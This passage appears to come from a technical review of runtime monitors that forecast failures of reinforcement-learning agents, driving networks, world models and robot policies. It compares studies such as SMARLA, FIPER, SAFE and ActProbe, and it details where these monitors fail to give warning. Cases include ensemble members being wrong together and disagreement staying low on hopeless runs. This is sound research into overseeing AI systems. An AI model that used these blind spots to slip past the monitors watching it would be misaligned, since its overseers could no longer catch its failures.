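The monitor can use one of three rules, raising the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, when the average does, or when the lower end does.

The interval measures how much the trees' predictions of the run's outcome vary, so it describes the monitor's uncertainty rather than the agent's. The agent supplies only a single set of Q-values, with no indication of how reliable they are. The three rules are in effect three alarm thresholds. If 100 trees each vote yes or no, the upper-end rule needs 41 votes for a violation and the lower-end rule needs 60. The interval narrows as trees are added, even with no new data, so with 1,000 trees the upper-end rule would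 need about 47% of the votes.

### Warning time against false alarms

In the first task, Cart-Pole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, and a violation occurs if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth to gain speed without crossing the left edge of the track. In Highway Driving, the agent drives among other cars for up to 30 steps and must not hit them.

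Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs of each task. With the upper-end rule, it predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain-Car and 40 of 59 in Highway Driving. They let every run continue after the alarm to count the remaining steps.

| Task | Alarm rule | Mean steps left | Fewest steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | upper end | 104.5 | 67 | 11 |
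| Cart-Pole | average | 96.5 | 46 | 2 |
| Cart-Pole | lower end | 83.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Mountain-Car | upper end | 74.2 | 57 | 2 |
| Mountain-Car | average | 62.7 | 32 | 1 |
| Mountain-Car | lower end | 50.8 | 19 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | upper end | 3.1 | 1 | 46 |
| Highway Driving | average | 2.9 | 1 | 40 |
| Highway Driving | lower end | 3.0 | 1 | 38 |

In Cart-Pole, the choice of rule is a trade-off between earlier warnings and fewer false alarms. Switching from the upper end to the average shortens the warning by eight steps and removes nine of the 11 false alarms. Switching from the average to the lower end removes the last two, but at least one alarm then comes only eight steps before the violation. That is early enough if the response takes five steps, but if it takes 20, the average is the better choice.

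No rule works well on the highway task. Alarms come about three steps before the collision on average, not counting collisions the monitor missed. The upper-end rule misses 19 collisions and gives 40 correct alarms and 46 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are right. The paper reports a precision of about 97% for this task, but that is an average weighted by class size, so the 941 safe runs count far more than the 59 collisions.

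The paper also describes the highway predictions as highly accurate after ten steps. However, the average alarm under the upper-end rule comes at step 4, three steps before the collision, so a typical predicted collision happens around step 7 and many of the collisions are over by step 10.

### How much of the lead time comes from slow dynamics

Violations in Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car develop slowly. In the example runs that Zolfagharian and colleagues plot, the predicted risk climbs as the cart drifts towards its boundary, or as the car rolls down the right-hand slope too fast to stop before the left edge. Violations on the highway depend more on what other cars do, and the warning time is shorter, at three steps. Part of that difference is due to the shorter highway runs. The average highway alarm still comes with 45% of the run left, compared with 71% in Cart-Pole and 77% in Mountain-Car.

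In the standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, only the starting state is random. SMARLA also assumes an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. The starting state therefore determines the outcome, and an ideal forecaster could predict it at the first step. A lead time of 104 steps mostly reflects how long a failing cart takes to reach the boundary.

A useful baseline would be the same forest trained on the physical state. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that Q-values are more compact than raw state data, but a Mountain-Car state is two numbers, position and velocity, while the monitor's list for that task has 13,171 entries. The agent computes its Q-values from the state, so they can't add information about the run. At best they put the same information in a more convenient form, which may matter more when the state is a camera image.

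Elapsed time may also contribute. In a highway variant that counted visits to each group, some settings of $d$ gave a high risk at the first step, which then fell during safe runs. This is probably because a run that has just begun has few visits, like a run cut short by a collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore chose a setting whose initial risk was below the alarm threshold.

In many robot benchmarks the bias goes the other way, because failed runs continue to the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that successful runs on one benchmark took a median of 13 replanning steps and failures took 28, so the step count alone separated them with an AUROC of 1.000. Its remedy is to compare only runs still going at the same step, which would also suit SMARLA. *EgoOddball* (2026) reports that a similar control, for early exposure, lowered a robot monitor's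 AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

### Newer monitors that use the level of the value

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to robots with much richer inputs. *ACRO* (2026) feeds the last eight Q-values into a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability, so the monitor can respond to falling values as well as low ones. *ACRO* sets the alarm threshold so that about one in five successful runs raises at least one false alarm.

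With that threshold, the monitor caught 76% of failures on SimplerEnv and 85% on RoboCasa, two sets of simulated robot tasks. At 76% recall, precision would be 79% if half of all runs failed, but only 30% if one in ten did.

*ValueFormer* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate the value from camera images, so its signal does not come from inside the agent. Its training labels can fall and rise again because a robot that fumbles an object may still recover. When the researchers used records of human operators' takeovers as labels for mistakes, average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) on new data rose from 0.38 to 0.82. The monitor flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, but operators may react late, so this result does not show how often it gave warning before the failure.

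### Is value uncertainty a better signal?

SMARLA, *ACRO* and *ValueFormer* all use the level or pattern of the value estimate. Few studies directly test whether value uncertainty predicts failure. Most compare the uncertainty with another quantity, such as the error of the value estimate, or use it to trigger a backup controller and count the remaining failures.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) says current methods for estimating an agent's lack of knowledge about values are "brittle across environments". It proposes a method that brings the predicted uncertainty closer to the actual error of the value estimate in a simulated pole-swinging task. Comparing uncertainty with value error is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty predicts failure, because an agent can badly misjudge its future reward and still succeed.

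*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison of predicted uncertainty with real outcomes. It covers agents that predict a whole distribution of returns for each action instead of just the average. In theory, the spread of this distribution reflects chance in the environment. To measure how much the return really varies, Prasad saved simulated games at selected states, forced one of the agent's two highest-valued actions, and let the agent play on from there 2,000 times.

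Prasad's measure concerns differences in risk between the two actions:

$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1,Z_2)-|\mu_1-\mu_2| .$$

$W_1$ is the average gap between the two return distributions when each is sorted from worst to best, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means. Suppose one action always returns 1 and the other returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average gap is 1 and the means are equal, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the actions differ only in risk. If the second action instead returned 2 or 3 with equal probability, the average gap and the difference in means would both be 1.5, and $\Delta$ would be 0 because the second action is better in every case.

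Across 33 agents trained on three small Atari-style games, replays refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest predicted differences in risk, depending on the game and the training method. For the main method, the correlations between predicted and real differences in the three games were 0.02, −0.01 and −0.04. Shuffling the predictions among the states barely changed the refutation rate (81%, compared with 79% for the real predictions), so the agents' largest predicted differences were no more accurate than chance.

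The test can detect real risk. In a simple corridor game with gambles of known size, it confirmed 143 of 147 predictions, and the correlation was 0.92.

Some of the refuted predictions came from Breakout, a game in which the player must keep a ball in play. In 14 of the 70 Breakout states with the largest predicted differences, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 replays gave the same return, yet the agent still predicted a wide spread. Correcting this error would not be enough to forecast failure from the spread. The true spread is zero once failure is certain, so an accurate estimate would give no warning in the states where a warning is most justified.

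Prasad also trained five-member ensembles and averaged their predicted distributions. The refutation rates for the largest predictions fell from 95%, 100% and 95% to 81%, 98% and 57%, but the highest correlation with real differences was only 0.14. Because the experiment tested only averaging, it leaves open whether disagreement among the five members would have been informative. The whole study also compares the risk of two actions rather than predicting whether a run will fail.

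### Earlier experiments with backup policies

Older driving experiments were more encouraging. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), Hoel, Wolff and Laine simulated a truck that had to cross an intersection with a blocked view. One version used ten Q-networks and stopped the truck before the intersection when the variance of their estimates exceeded a threshold. During training, the other cars drove at up to 15 metres per second. When the researchers raised this to as much as 25, collisions increased sharply if no threshold was used. A strict threshold reduced collisions almost to zero, but more runs timed out.

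Fewer collisions don't prove that the signal picks the right moments to stop, because a truck that never enters an intersection can't collide in it. The results at normal speeds are more informative. A different version of the agent, a single network that predicts a distribution of returns, stopped when the spread exceeded a threshold. It had collisions in 0.2% of runs and took 39.2 seconds to cross on average, compared with 1.7% and 33.0 seconds without a threshold. An agent trained to be cautious throughout also had collisions in 0.2% of runs, but took 45.0 seconds. Since the threshold achieved the same collision rate with less waiting, the spread seems to have contained some information about when to wait.

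This does not necessarily contradict Prasad. The intersection has real randomness, since some cars are hidden and drivers may or may not turn. In that respect it resembles the corridor game, where the predicted spread was accurate. In the Atari-style games, chance rarely made one of the two best actions noticeably riskier than the other, so most of the large predicted differences were noise.

Disagreement among Q-networks also helped at normal speeds. With a threshold on the spread alone, a version with both signals had collisions in 0.3% of runs and a crossing time of 47.2 seconds. Adding a threshold on disagreement eliminated the collisions but increased the crossing time by 1.7 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks never learn to agree on them.

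Such thresholds can be set without recorded failures. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), the networks' relative disagreement (the standard deviation divided by the mean) settled at about 0.01 in ordinary driving, and the researchers set the limit at 0.02. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one, giving a conventional controller more influence over the action as disagreement grows.

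Other early work tested whether value uncertainty can be used to recognise unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues found ensembles more reliable than dropout, which needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), however, both methods did poorly at recognising states made of pure noise, and two others did much better. Neither result establishes whether uncertainty predicts the agent's failures, and *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls for more research into how uncertainty relates to the return an agent achieves.

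### Why disagreement can miss hopeless runs

There is also reason to expect little disagreement among Q-networks when failure is nearly certain. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, used this disagreement to choose practice goals for agents in mazes and for simulated robots. They argue that the networks in an ensemble agree on high values for easy goals and low values for goals that are far too hard, and disagree most about goals at the edge of the agent's ability. Practising those goals sped up learning on most of their tasks.

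Their direct evidence for this pattern is heat maps from two mazes. Early in training, disagreement was spread almost evenly. Later it was concentrated along the boundary between places the agent could and could not reach, and it moved outward as the agent improved. The maps show where disagreement was high during training, but they do not test whether it predicts failure in a finished agent.

If the pattern holds after training, it is a serious problem for a monitor that relies on disagreement. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at each of three goals, with success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%. Disagreement between the networks is high for the middle goal and equally low for the other two. Of the 150 failures, 95 come from the hardest goal, where disagreement is low. The middle goal accounts for a third of the failures and a third of the successes, so disagreement has an AUROC of 0.5. The average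 value estimate, which is lowest for the hardest goal and highest for the easiest, has an AUROC of 0.90.

A monitor could combine the average estimate with the standard deviation, for example by raising an alarm when the average minus the standard deviation falls below a limit. This would flag hopeless runs as well as doubtful ones. But in this example, even the AUROC of 0.90 comes entirely from differences between goals. Among the 100 runs at the middle goal, a value estimate that depends only on the goal has an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, the estimate would have to change during the run as things start to go wrong.

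## Experiments with ensemble disagreement in driving and learned world models

Ensemble members can disagree about future reward, as Q-networks do in reinforcement learning, or about something more immediate, such as which way to steer now or where an object will be after the next push. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether disagreement about steering predicts that a simulated car is about to leave the road.

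### A simulated car and 265 failures

All the networks in the study follow NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design, which converts each camera image into a steering angle. Developers train the network to imitate a human driver's recorded steering. It doesn't estimate reward, so it has no Q-values for a monitor like SMARLA to use. The car circles closed tracks in the Udacity driving simulator at 30 miles per hour, and a failure occurs when it leaves the track.

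The test set contains 265 failures from 71 recorded laps. In 21 laps, a network trained on sunny driving drove in extreme weather, such as snow at night. Another 30 laps had rain, fog or snow of varying strength, but without drastic changes in light. The remaining 20 took place in sunshine with networks that researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by mislabelling some of the training data.

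Grewal and colleagues used two measures of uncertainty, one of which was the disagreement in steering angle within a deep ensemble of 2 to 120 copies of DAVE-2, all trained on the same 32,000 images of sunny conditions.

The second, Monte Carlo dropout, gets many predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and passes the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time. The variance of the resulting angles serves as the uncertainty, as it does for an ensemble.

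The best version switched off 5% of units and used 32 passes. More passes did not improve it. The method needs only one trained network, but Grewal and colleagues had to add dropout layers throughout DAVE-2 and retrain it.

Neither method needs recorded failures to set its threshold. The researchers took the highest score in each one-second window of a normal sunny lap and fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, with shape $\kappa$ and scale $\theta$. The threshold $\tau$ is the point where the fitted cumulative probability reaches a chosen level, which for the ensembles was

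$$F(\tau;\kappa,\theta)=0.999 .$$

In theory, only one normal window in 1,000 then sets off an alarm. But a lap averages about 5,000 images, or 340 windows at 15 images a second, so the threshold depends on the shape of the curve where there is almost no data.

### Warnings at one, two and three seconds

The comparison included two earlier monitors. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which uses only the camera images and no information from the driving network. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on sunny driving, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar scene. In its original test, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

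*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses the driving network itself to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. The result is a map of the parts of the image that affect steering most. The version in the comparison raises an alarm when this map changes sharply from one image to the next.

Grewal and colleagues checked for an alarm in windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. Earlier work with the simulator had found three seconds to be enough to avoid a failure at this speed. The main score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, with much more weight on recall:

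$$F_3=\frac{10\,P R}{9P+R}.$$

The table gives averages over the two weather conditions and the faulty networks, in per cent.

| Monitor | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s | Recall at 3 s | Precision at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 84 | 71 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 81 | 79 | 69 | 83 | 34 |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 | 64 | 53 |
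| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 | 82 | 24 |

At three seconds, every monitor except SelfOracle catches between 82% and 84% of failures, and the differences in F3 come almost entirely from false alarms. The ensemble of 50 catches no more failures than the ensemble of five. F3 obscures much of the difference in false alarms. In extreme weather, the five-network ensemble had an F3 of 87 although only about 42% of its alarms were correct.

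The thresholds explain part of the gap in precision. Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold at which it scored best. For ThirdEye this was the 95th percentile of normal driving, which implies about 17 false alarms per sunny lap. The ensembles' threshold implies about one every three laps. The researchers also used the test runs to pick the best of 30 ensembles, whereas SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one configuration. This favours the ensembles, though they also did well at the other thresholds.

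The ranking of the older monitors is less certain. In ThirdEye's original evaluation, which used largely the same recordings, ThirdEye's average F3 was 85 and SelfOracle's was 57. In the new study, ThirdEye averaged 66 and SelfOracle 75. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed scores to using each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier work had treated every 15 images as one second.

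Small ensembles were also the fastest option. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor and 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 13.6 for 32 dropout passes. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. These times reflect the small size of DAVE-2, which takes up less than five megabytes, and are a poor guide to the speed of an ensemble of large language models.

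### What the weather results can show

In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 had 100% recall in the one-, two- and three-second windows. In moderate weather, its recall was 100% at one and two seconds but only 70% at three. With faulty networks, its recall was 100% at one second, 97% at two and 81% at three.

Scores are highest in extreme weather, but those results reveal the least about timing. The snow and darkness last for the whole lap, so if the networks disagree about every dark, snowy image, the alarm will be on before each failure and also while the car is driving safely. The study defines false alarms as coming only from sunny laps, so it would not count the ones in snow. (Another passage says that the researchers measured precision in the abnormal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with this definition.) A constant weather alarm would be a sensible reason to slow down, but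 it would not forecast when the car will leave the road.

The declining recall in moderate weather and with faulty networks is more informative, because it suggests that the disagreement was responding at least partly to something that developed over the last few seconds.

### Whose uncertainty the ensembles measured

Grewal and colleagues reused recordings that Stocco and colleagues had assembled for ThirdEye. A DAVE-2 network from the SelfOracle study drove the weather laps, and the 20 damaged networks drove the others. The ensembles were new networks that scored the recorded images afterwards, so they were not driving when the cars failed.

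This matters less in bad weather, because the ensemble members had learned from the same kind of sunny images as the driving network and were probably unreliable in similar scenes. But in the sunny laps with faulty networks, only the driving network was damaged. A likely explanation for the warnings is that it let the car drift towards the edge. The camera then showed views that are rare in human driving, and the ensemble members disagreed about how to steer back. If so, the ensemble was detecting the car's bad position rather than the driving network's uncertainty.

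A simple baseline would be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, which is available from the simulator. SelfOracle is a partial substitute, since it uses reconstruction error to measure how unfamiliar an image is. It caught 41% of these failures at three seconds, against 81% for the ensemble, so the ensemble must have detected something that reconstruction error missed.

The result therefore supports using an ensemble as an independent check, but it doesn't establish that an agent's own uncertainty rises before the agent fails. Five copies of a damaged network, all trained on the same wrong labels, might agree on the wrong steering angle.

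ThirdEye's original experiment comes closer to testing the failing agent, because it used maps from the damaged networks themselves. At three seconds, ThirdEye caught essentially all of their failures, with a precision of 69%. However, its maps show which pixels affect the steering rather than measuring uncertainty, and they too may change because the car is in an unusual place.

A single network's uncertainty can also fail to match its errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated test cases in which dropout networks were uncertain but correct, or certain but wrong. The uncertain-but-correct cases lowered a monitor's F3 score by 18 points. Because the researchers searched for difficult cases, the drop shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are on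 an ordinary lap.

### Disagreement about imagined futures

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An agent can feed these predictions back into the model to simulate a plan before acting. Several planning methods penalise or cut short simulated sequences on which an ensemble of world models disagrees. If this disagreement tracked prediction error, it could warn of failures very early, before the agent took the first step of a bad plan.

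Three studies from 2026 examine that condition. They compare disagreement with prediction error but do not test whether the agent later fails its task.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) used a simulated task called Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their world model first passes each image through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that is frozen (not changed by training). A smaller network then predicts the next set of image features. They trained three of these predictors and converted the predicted features into a block position to measure the error in pixels.

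Disagreement tracked position error reasonably well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean that both rank the predictions in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated). It also distinguished the worst quarter of predictions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80. But by step 15 of an imagined sequence, the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

Pooling all steps makes the signal look better than it is. Disagreement and error both grow as the imagined sequence gets longer, so high disagreement may only mean that the prediction is for a late step. Khan and Šiljak found that a step counter ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did. They obtained the lower correlations by comparing only predictions for the same step.

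Disagreement can also stop predicting error when the agent does something unfamiliar. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors that also used frozen DINOv2 features, for a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). In a follow-up that varied the starting situation and the actions separately, unfamiliarity in either one weakened the correlation.

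Even 0.678 may overstate how well disagreement forecasts an agent's failures, because Vakalis measured the error in image features. In Push-T, disagreement ranked feature errors far better than errors in the block's position.

Disagreement tracked error better in two other designs, with a correlation of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. Both figures pool situations ranging from more to less familiar, so they may partly reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Vakalis also tried adding a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement score. This slightly improved the ranking for the DINOv2 predictors but made it slightly worse for the other two designs.

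### Why ensemble members can be wrong together

Suppose that $M$ members predict $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$, with average $\bar\mu$, and the true outcome is $y$. Their average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The first part is the error that the members share, which can't be measured until the outcome is known. For example, suppose a block on a slippery floor will slide 30 pixels, but three predictors trained on a normal floor predict 10, 11 and 12. The shared part is 361 and the disagreement is 0.67. On the normal floor, the block moves 11 pixels and the predictions are 8, 11 and 14. The shared part is zero and the disagreement is 6, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off on the normal floor instead of the slippery one.

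Adding members to an ensemble makes the estimate of their disagreement more precise but does not reveal the error they share. This may be why the driving ensemble of 50 caught no more failures at three seconds than the ensemble of five.

Khan and Šiljak observed the same reversal in their simulator. When they made the floor slippery partway through a sequence, the error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged sequences, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

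The frozen image features contained some information about the slippery floor, so a complete lack of it does not explain the failure. A separate classifier, given features from the same three consecutive images as the predictors, could tell slippery sequences from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

The predictors made almost no use of the block's motion between images. Khan and Šiljak tested this by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the predictors' feature error by less than 3%. Substituting earlier images from a different sequence changed it by at least 6%, so the predictions did depend on what the earlier images contained.

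The ensemble members could predict most of the training data without using motion. Friction was always the same, and the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current image and the next action were nearly enough to predict what came next. All three members learned to predict without motion, and all three were wrong in the same way when it began to matter. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, since no member would have learned to use the missing evidence. They did not test an ensemble with different vision networks, and their members received only about 5% of the training steps of the publicly released model. But the released model did not use motion either, so undertraining does not explain that part of the result.

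Disagreement can also miss errors that build up when a model runs on its own predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used by Dreamer, an agent that learns largely from imagined experience. They measured disagreement among five predictors over imagined 50-step sequences in four simulated movement tasks. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

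Berger and colleagues think the imagined sequence drifts towards situations that are common in the training data, where the predictors agree because they have seen many examples, even though the real body would be in a different situation. By contrast, a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because the researchers chose the unfamiliar states with the highest disagreement, and extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This selection effect cannot explain the results from familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew. The drift also did not occur in Push-T, where disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, although it was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

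Comparing each prediction with the agent's next observation avoids the problem of shared error because it uses the true outcome. When Khan and Šiljak shoved the block by 80 pixels without warning, this comparison flagged 85% of the sequences at a 5% false alarm rate, while disagreement flagged 6%. The comparison can't be used to reject a plan in advance because it requires the next image. It could still give a useful early warning if the robot has enough steps left to recover, but the experiment did not measure how many of the shoves would have caused the task to fail.

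## Experiments with internal features of robot policies

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" into movements of an arm and gripper. Like the driving networks in the previous experiments, they learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they have no value estimates to monitor. An ensemble would also need a lot of computing power, since OpenVLA, an openly released example, has seven billion parameters. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in a single policy. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of such models at 80–90% on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones.

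Most of these policies output a sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, from each new image. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes a new image and plans again. If the policy plans 16 movements, the robot might carry out the first eight and discard the rest.

### FIPER: an alarm that needs two signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It combines a signal from the policy's inputs with one from its outputs.

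The input signal measures novelty by random network distillation. The policy's encoder $h$ turns the camera images and the robot's position into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the policy works from. FIPER trains a network $f$ to copy the outputs of a fixed random network $g$ on embeddings from successful runs. The novelty score for an observation $o$ is the copying error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes:

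$$s(o)=\lVert f(h(o))-g(h(o))\rVert .$$

The output signal measures the policy's uncertainty over actions. The same image can lead to different action chunks, so FIPER samples a batch of them at every decision. For each step of the chunk, it sorts the proposed positions into bins and computes the entropy of their distribution over the bins, then adds up these entropies. Variance would be misleading because when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, half the proposals may go left and half right, which gives a large variance even though both plans are good. Two tight clusters that fill two bins equally have an entropy of only $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, while proposals scattered evenly over eight bins have an entropy of $\ln 8\approx 2.08$.

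A policy can often handle one strange image, so FIPER sums each signal over a sliding window of recent decisions. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

The thresholds come from conformal calibration, which uses held-out successful runs to limit false alarms to a chosen rate $\alpha$. In its simplest form, the method takes the highest score from each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these scores in ascending order, and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 50 runs and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 46th score. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. This limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has, but it does not cover missed failures. With only ten successful runs,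 the number FIPER had for each real-robot task, the method cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, changing the objects or starting positions to cause failures. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. FIPER averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair, and its alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. The most accurate earlier method scored 0.69, with alarms at 35%. The entropy signal alone scored 0.74, with alarms at 25%, so adding the novelty signal made FIPER somewhat more accurate but delayed its alarms.

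The results depend heavily on the type of threshold and on whether one signal or both must exceed it.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, separate threshold for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, separate threshold for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

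The headline figures come from the first row. Its thresholds are quantiles computed separately at each step, so the guarantee for whole runs does not cover them. In this row, 35% of successful runs set off an alarm, although the target false alarm rates were between 1% and 10%. The conformal band has the guarantee, but it catches fewer failures and does so later. Its false alarm rate of 16% is still above the target, probably because some of the successful test runs were in altered scenes that did not resemble the calibration runs.

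The alarm times in the table are measured from the start of the run, not from when the robot dropped a block or pushed it the wrong way, so they are not lead times.

### SAFE: a failure score learned from activations

SAFE learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. At each decision, Gu and colleagues combine the activations in the policy's last layer into one vector $e_t$. A small network $g$ then turns the vector into a number, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running sum

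$$s_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_k)\bigr).$$

Training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones, so each run only has to be labeled as a success or a failure. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. A single SAFE monitor covers many tasks, and the main test uses tasks it wasn't trained on.

The table gives the average AUROC over simulated tasks, using three vision-language-action models.

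| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, best version | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance to stored activations, best version | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, running sum | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Token probabilities, which only two of the three models provide, did little better than chance. The activations were more informative. Checking whether the current activations were closer to those of past failures or past successes, which requires no trained probe, worked almost as well as SAFE on familiar tasks.

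In the published examples, the alarm tends to follow a visible mistake, such as a missed grasp or an object slipping from the gripper. Such an alarm detects the mistake and predicts that the run will fail. It may still leave the robot time to try again, but it does not show that the activations changed before the mistake.

SAFE also uses conformal thresholds, which it calibrates on familiar tasks and applies to new ones. In three of the five test settings, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit. The conformal guarantee on false alarms assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a new task breaks that assumption.

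On a real robot arm, no method scored above 0.64 on new tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Unlike in many of the simulations, all real runs of a task lasted the same time and each task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so neither counting steps nor knowing which tasks were hard could have helped predict failures.

### ActProbe and the case for looking inside

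Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, ask whether a monitor needs the activations at all. ActProbe computes two numbers from the action chunks that the policy sends to the robot. The first measures how much the policy has changed its plan. Suppose each chunk $a_t$ covers $H$ steps and the policy replans every $s$ steps. Two consecutive chunks then overlap for $H-s$ steps, and the temporal consistency error is the average squared difference between them,

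$$\text{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s}-a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the number of values in each action and $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action that the policy planned at step $t$ for step $t+i$. The second number is the overall size of the chunk, $\lVert a_t\rVert$, since a robot in trouble often makes large corrections. A small LSTM combines the two into a probability of failure. It also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description, so it does not rely on actions alone.

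The researchers compared ActProbe with SAFE and other monitors on simulated tasks with four robot policies. They varied each monitor's threshold and plotted the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, against the average alarm time as a fraction of the run. The hypervolume is the area that this curve dominates. For example, a monitor with a single operating point, where the F1 score is 0.8 and the average alarm comes 40% of the way through the run, would have a hypervolume of $0.8\times 0.6=0.48$. ActProbe improved on the earlier monitors' hypervolume by 12.7% on average. Part of this improvement may come from the thresholds, which were constant for ActProbe but varied over time for the others.

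A second comparison measured AUROC, without thresholds, from the first quarter of each run. On new tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74 and SAFE's running-sum version averaged 0.65. On familiar tasks they were almost level, at 0.77 and 0.76. The absolute scores may be too high for both methods, because if successful runs stop early, their first quarters are shorter, and that length alone can reveal the outcome.

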